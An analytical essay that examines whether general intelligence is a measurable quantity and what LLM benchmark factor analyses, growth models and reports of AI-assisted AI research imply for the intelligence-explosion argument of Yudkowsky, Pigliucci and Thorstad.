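Earlier in 2008, Yudkowsky had been less cautious. He drew intelligence as a single line, with a mouse and a chimpanzee towards the left, the "village idiot" and Einstein almost touching, and superhuman minds far to the right. He was objecting to the common picture that puts Einstein at the far end of the scale. He placed the two men so close together because their brains have nearly the same design.

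One commenter accepted the order of the minds but asked what the scale was. Einstein might be 20 per cent smarter than the commenter, or three times, or ten times, and each answer would be right on some scale. Another commenter, Anna Salamon, distinguished the effort needed to design a mind from what the mind can accomplish. Measured by design effort, the gap between a chimpanzee and a human is obviously much larger than the gap between two people, but this is less obvious when the gaps are measured by accomplishment. Yudkowsky granted that these were different scales but doubted that they would diverge as much as his readers thought. The definition he published that October concerns accomplishment, so similarity of design can't justify the distances in the drawing. By the measure of accomplishment, Einstein would be close to the village idiot at learning to speak but far from him at physics.

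A decade later, in a conversation with the writer Sam Harris that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky still described intelligence as pushing the future up a preference ordering, and called learning the key to generality. He still spoke of something like a single dimension on which people are more competent than chimpanzees, chimpanzees than mice, and mice than spiders, but he now presented this as an observation that a theory of intelligence has to explain. He suggested that someone asked to define fire centuries ago would have done better to describe the hot, bright stuff that spreads along wood than to call it an element.

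Yudkowsky also described "a sort of general factor" of how well a mind copes with complicated problems. Chimpanzees may be better than people at fishing for ants with a stick, but he thought this counted for little, because the skill plays no large part in the economy and doesn't contribute to many other things. This rule for weighting skills is sensible when the comparison is so lopsided, but it would help less in a close contest between two machines. In 2008 Yudkowsky had objected to using a market to value a system's resources, because a more powerful system might value them differently. The same objection applies to using the human economy to judge which skills matter.

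By 2025 Yudkowsky admitted that the measure was missing. That year he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of its online supplement titled *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they answer "Yes" but concede that no mature theory of generality exists. They say that one mind is more general than another if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but that they cannot quantify the environments or the challenges in them. They suggest judging generality by how much a system can learn, not by how much it knows. Someone who memorizes the route to each shop may drive those routes faster, but someone who has studied a map can find the way to anywhere in town.

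Another page of the supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction has an objective score, the logarithm of the probability that a mind gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the true answer a probability of 0.5 scores −1 bit, and one who gave it 0.8 scores about −0.3. Steering has no common standard, because two equally skilled generals may want opposite things. Even the prediction score applies only to a given set of questions. If one machine is better at forecasting the weather and another at forecasting share prices, which one scores higher overall can depend on how many questions of each kind the test includes.

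### How much of Pigliucci's objection survives

Yudkowsky's definition answers the complaint that "intelligence" has no definite meaning in the argument for an intelligence explosion. Philosophers need not agree on what the word means, as long as the person making the prediction defines it. The definition also improves on Chalmers's unspecified quantity G in one respect, because bits are a definite unit once people have fixed a task, its possible outcomes and a way of counting them. Nobody can then turn rapid progress into slow progress by relabelling the scores.

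Pigliucci's complaint about measurement still holds in a narrower form. Unless a new generation of machines is better than the last at everything, whether it counts as more intelligent can depend on the choice of tasks. Economists have a similar problem with inflation. When all prices rise a thousandfold, every basket of goods shows hyperinflation, but when some prices rise and others fall, whether there is any inflation can depend on the choice of basket. Yudkowsky's strong claim from 2007 also requires a way to compare the sizes of improvements in different abilities, which neither the 2008 definition nor the later accounts provide.

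The definition also cannot establish that machine abilities improve together, or how much more capable a machine becomes by working on itself. Two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

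## What evidence from AI systems says about the two disputed points

In 2009, few machines could provide evidence on whether machine abilities improve together or whether a machine can keep improving itself. Pigliucci remarked then that AI had little progress to show, which is no longer true. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI company Anthropic's model Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software.

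This progress does not settle Pigliucci's conceptual point, because a machine could get much better at many things without having more of any single quality. Claude is one of many hundreds of language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, solve problems and write code. But researchers have given large numbers of these models the same tests, so they can check whether models that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on the others.

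### One factor or several

To extract a general factor, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale the columns so that scores on every test vary by the same amount. They calculate how strongly each pair of tests is correlated, then find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In principal component analysis, the simplest method, this sum is called the first component. With five uncorrelated tests, it would account for 20 per cent of the variation. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.5, it would account for 60 per cent, and at 0.9 for 92 per cent. Factor analysis is similar, but also allows for variation specific to each test. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation.

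The general factor tends to be larger in language models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of subjects including school mathematics, history, common sense, and medical and legal knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. They think the factor is so strong partly because many of the tests have hundreds of questions, which reduces the effect of luck. The tests were also less varied than those psychologists give to people, and none covered spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or just expertise that the models acquired in training.

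*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text), which together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. But the factors overlapped, with comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so a single factor could still summarize much of the same data, and the result conflicts less with the study above than it first appears to.

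The better evidence in Burnell and colleagues' data against intelligence being a single quantity comes from models trained to follow instructions. These tended to do better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which suggests that a change that improves one ability can damage another. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor, but a second method, better suited to small samples, produced similar factors.

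More recent studies mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and 10 well-known tests. It treats this partly as a fault in the tests, many of which measure the same thing.

The research group Epoch AI relies on the same pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, then adjusts these values to fit the scores. One scale works quite well because the benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

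A single measure of general capability does not fully explain AI models' benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component, general capability, accounts for about half the variance. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant, but a colleague who saw the list of benchmarks immediately recognized it as "Claude". Models that score high on this second component are relatively good at operating software over many steps and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five that score highest on it are all Claude models.

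The general factor may also have weakened. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming through successive periods. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 on, when developers had begun to build models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that specialized abilities are developing beneath the general factor, but the later figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm it. The drop could also occur because models are approaching full marks on the tests. The small differences that remain between them are then mostly noise, which does not correlate from one test to another.

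### Size, training data and uneven profiles

A strong shared factor doesn't show that a single ability underlies it. Larger cities have more dentists, bakeries and bus stops, so a factor analysis of those counts across cities would find one dominant factor, which would be population rather than an ability.

Size may have the same effect in language models. A model with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, can learn more from its data, and developers train most models on overlapping collections of internet text on many subjects. Larger models could therefore be better at both history and arithmetic even if the two skills were unrelated. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Release dates can also inflate the correlations, since Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

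Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. Controlling for model size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some, but far from all, of the overlap. Ordinary factor analysis gave a dominant factor accounting for 72 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns's preferred analysis split that factor into two large ones, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent, and a smaller third.

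Kearns presents the factor's split as a benefit of separating a model's size from its abilities, but another result in the thesis points to a different cause. An analysis that ignored size and allowed only for the S-shaped curve along which scores rise from guesswork to full marks split the factor in almost exactly the same way. Whether one factor dominates can therefore depend on how a researcher converts test scores into abilities.

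Epoch AI distinguishes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Ned Block's "bag of tricks" would be a contingent world. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the Claude component, since Anthropic's effort on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialized training data, which they would have less reason to do if any improvement carried over to everything else.

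Even if each ability needs separate work, all of them could keep improving for as long as developers kept paying for that work. This weakens a simple form of Pigliucci's objection, because separate abilities need not stop a general rise. But the rise would be less automatic than Good supposed, because a machine that got better at designing machines would still have to work separately on each of its successor's other abilities.

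Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) also provides evidence of uneven profiles. According to Krakauer, it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper bases this definition on a theory of human abilities that puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Because the definition requires versatility, a model that was brilliant at mathematics but had a serious gap elsewhere would fall short, even though an average or a general factor could hide that gap.

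Scores also vary with how testers run a model. For its component analysis, Epoch AI took each model's best score across different reasoning settings. Suppose a model scores 100 per cent on a reasoning test with a setup adapted to it, and 70 per cent with the standard one. Both scores depend on the setup as well as the model's reasoning ability, so anyone measuring improvement from one generation to the next would have to decide which setup to use for both generations.

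Even where one factor fits the data well, its scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI calls a value on its index "an abstract number" and converts it into an expected score on each benchmark. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The index can support a claim that new models are better than old ones on most tests, but not, by itself, a claim that each generation improves by as much as the last.

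### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

An intelligence explosion does not strictly need a general factor, only self-reinforcing skills in AI research, as Chalmers's argument from G allows. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky described the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more capability a system gains by using its existing capability to improve itself, for example by adding computing power or developing better algorithms.

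Yudkowsky illustrated the idea of an AI repeatedly improving itself with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released at once had been enough to reach 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, but it shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software can start the next round immediately, while one that needs faster chips may have to wait for a factory to make them.

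Yudkowsky called the most pessimistic possibility a "fizzle", in which an AI's gain is only the logarithm of the work it puts in because the easy improvements run out quickly. With 1,024 units of work and base-2 logarithms, the gain is 10. If the AI adds those 10 units to its original work and tries again, the gain rises only to 10.014 and hardly changes after that. With better returns, similar to those of the world economy, AI would speed up growth gradually and people would have some time to react.

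Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence for an intelligence explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection also does not involve research, and engineers may run out of easy improvements at a different rate.

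Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a more precise condition in a 2025 analysis for the research organisation Forethought. Progress accelerates if capability doubles more than once for each doubling of research input. Assume that machines do the research, and that machines twice as capable do twice as much of it in the same time. If each doubling of capability takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before, it takes only 0.7 times as long, because the machines doing the research are twice as capable. If each doubling takes four times as much research, it takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes exactly twice as much research, the pace stays constant.

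### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. Unlike Pigliucci, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines could come close to the human level. Thorstad's objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and only enormous increases in staff and money kept Moore's law going. Thorstad thinks AI researchers will have the same trouble even if they are machines, because the problems themselves become harder no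 matter who works on them.

That may well be true, but harder research does not by itself prevent acceleration, as the case of 1.4 times as much research per doubling shows. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already include diminishing research productivity. Whether progress accelerates depends on how fast the difficulty grows, and on one measure Moore's law favors the argument for an explosion. If productivity fell eighteenfold while chips improved at a steady rate, research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings for each doubling of research, far more than Eth and Davidson's condition requires.

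But Thorstad argues separately that transistor counts don't measure capability. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and some other fields, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

This is a stronger objection, although "linear" depends on the scale. In chess ratings, an extra 400 points means roughly ten times better odds against the same opponent, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites defenders to supply a measure that shows sustained exponential growth, but they could do so too easily by picking a convenient one. The relevant quantity is how much AI research a machine can do, and neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure it.

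Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks depends less on the choice of scale. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better chips need factories, equipment, materials and energy, and it is hard to see how all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that an intelligent system will look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push out the rod that slows their reaction. That is a good reason to expect such a system to get around some bottlenecks, but not much reason to expect it to get around all of them, and one that remains may be enough to slow the process.

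Thorstad argues that an explosion is such an extraordinary prediction that it needs strong evidence that rapid growth will continue through many rounds of improvement, though he does not claim it is physically impossible. Rapid growth over a few rounds would not be enough evidence. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued, but the trend did not continue.

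### AI systems doing AI research

Since Thorstad's paper appeared, AI systems have begun to take a real part in AI research. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it uses its most capable models extensively for research and engineering.

Claude also seems to be getting better at deciding what to do next, which is a large part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

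These reports show that AI now contributes to making better AI, which in 2010 was still mostly a prediction. They do not measure how much improvement AI's work produces. Claude could do all of Anthropic's research while each new model improved on the last by less and less.

An estimate of speed comes closer, since it compares research with and without AI. In the same risk report, according to Benzinga, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Because of bottlenecks, a large contribution can have a modest effect. If an AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.33 times as fast. But even an exact figure would cover only one round, and the returns depend on how much more each later model speeds up research.

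The Next Web also reports a trend measured in fixed units. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own. That length has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. High returns on reinvestment would produce this acceleration, but so would more money, computing power and human researchers. To separate these effects, someone would have to hold the other inputs fixed and compare how quickly each generation of AI improves the next.
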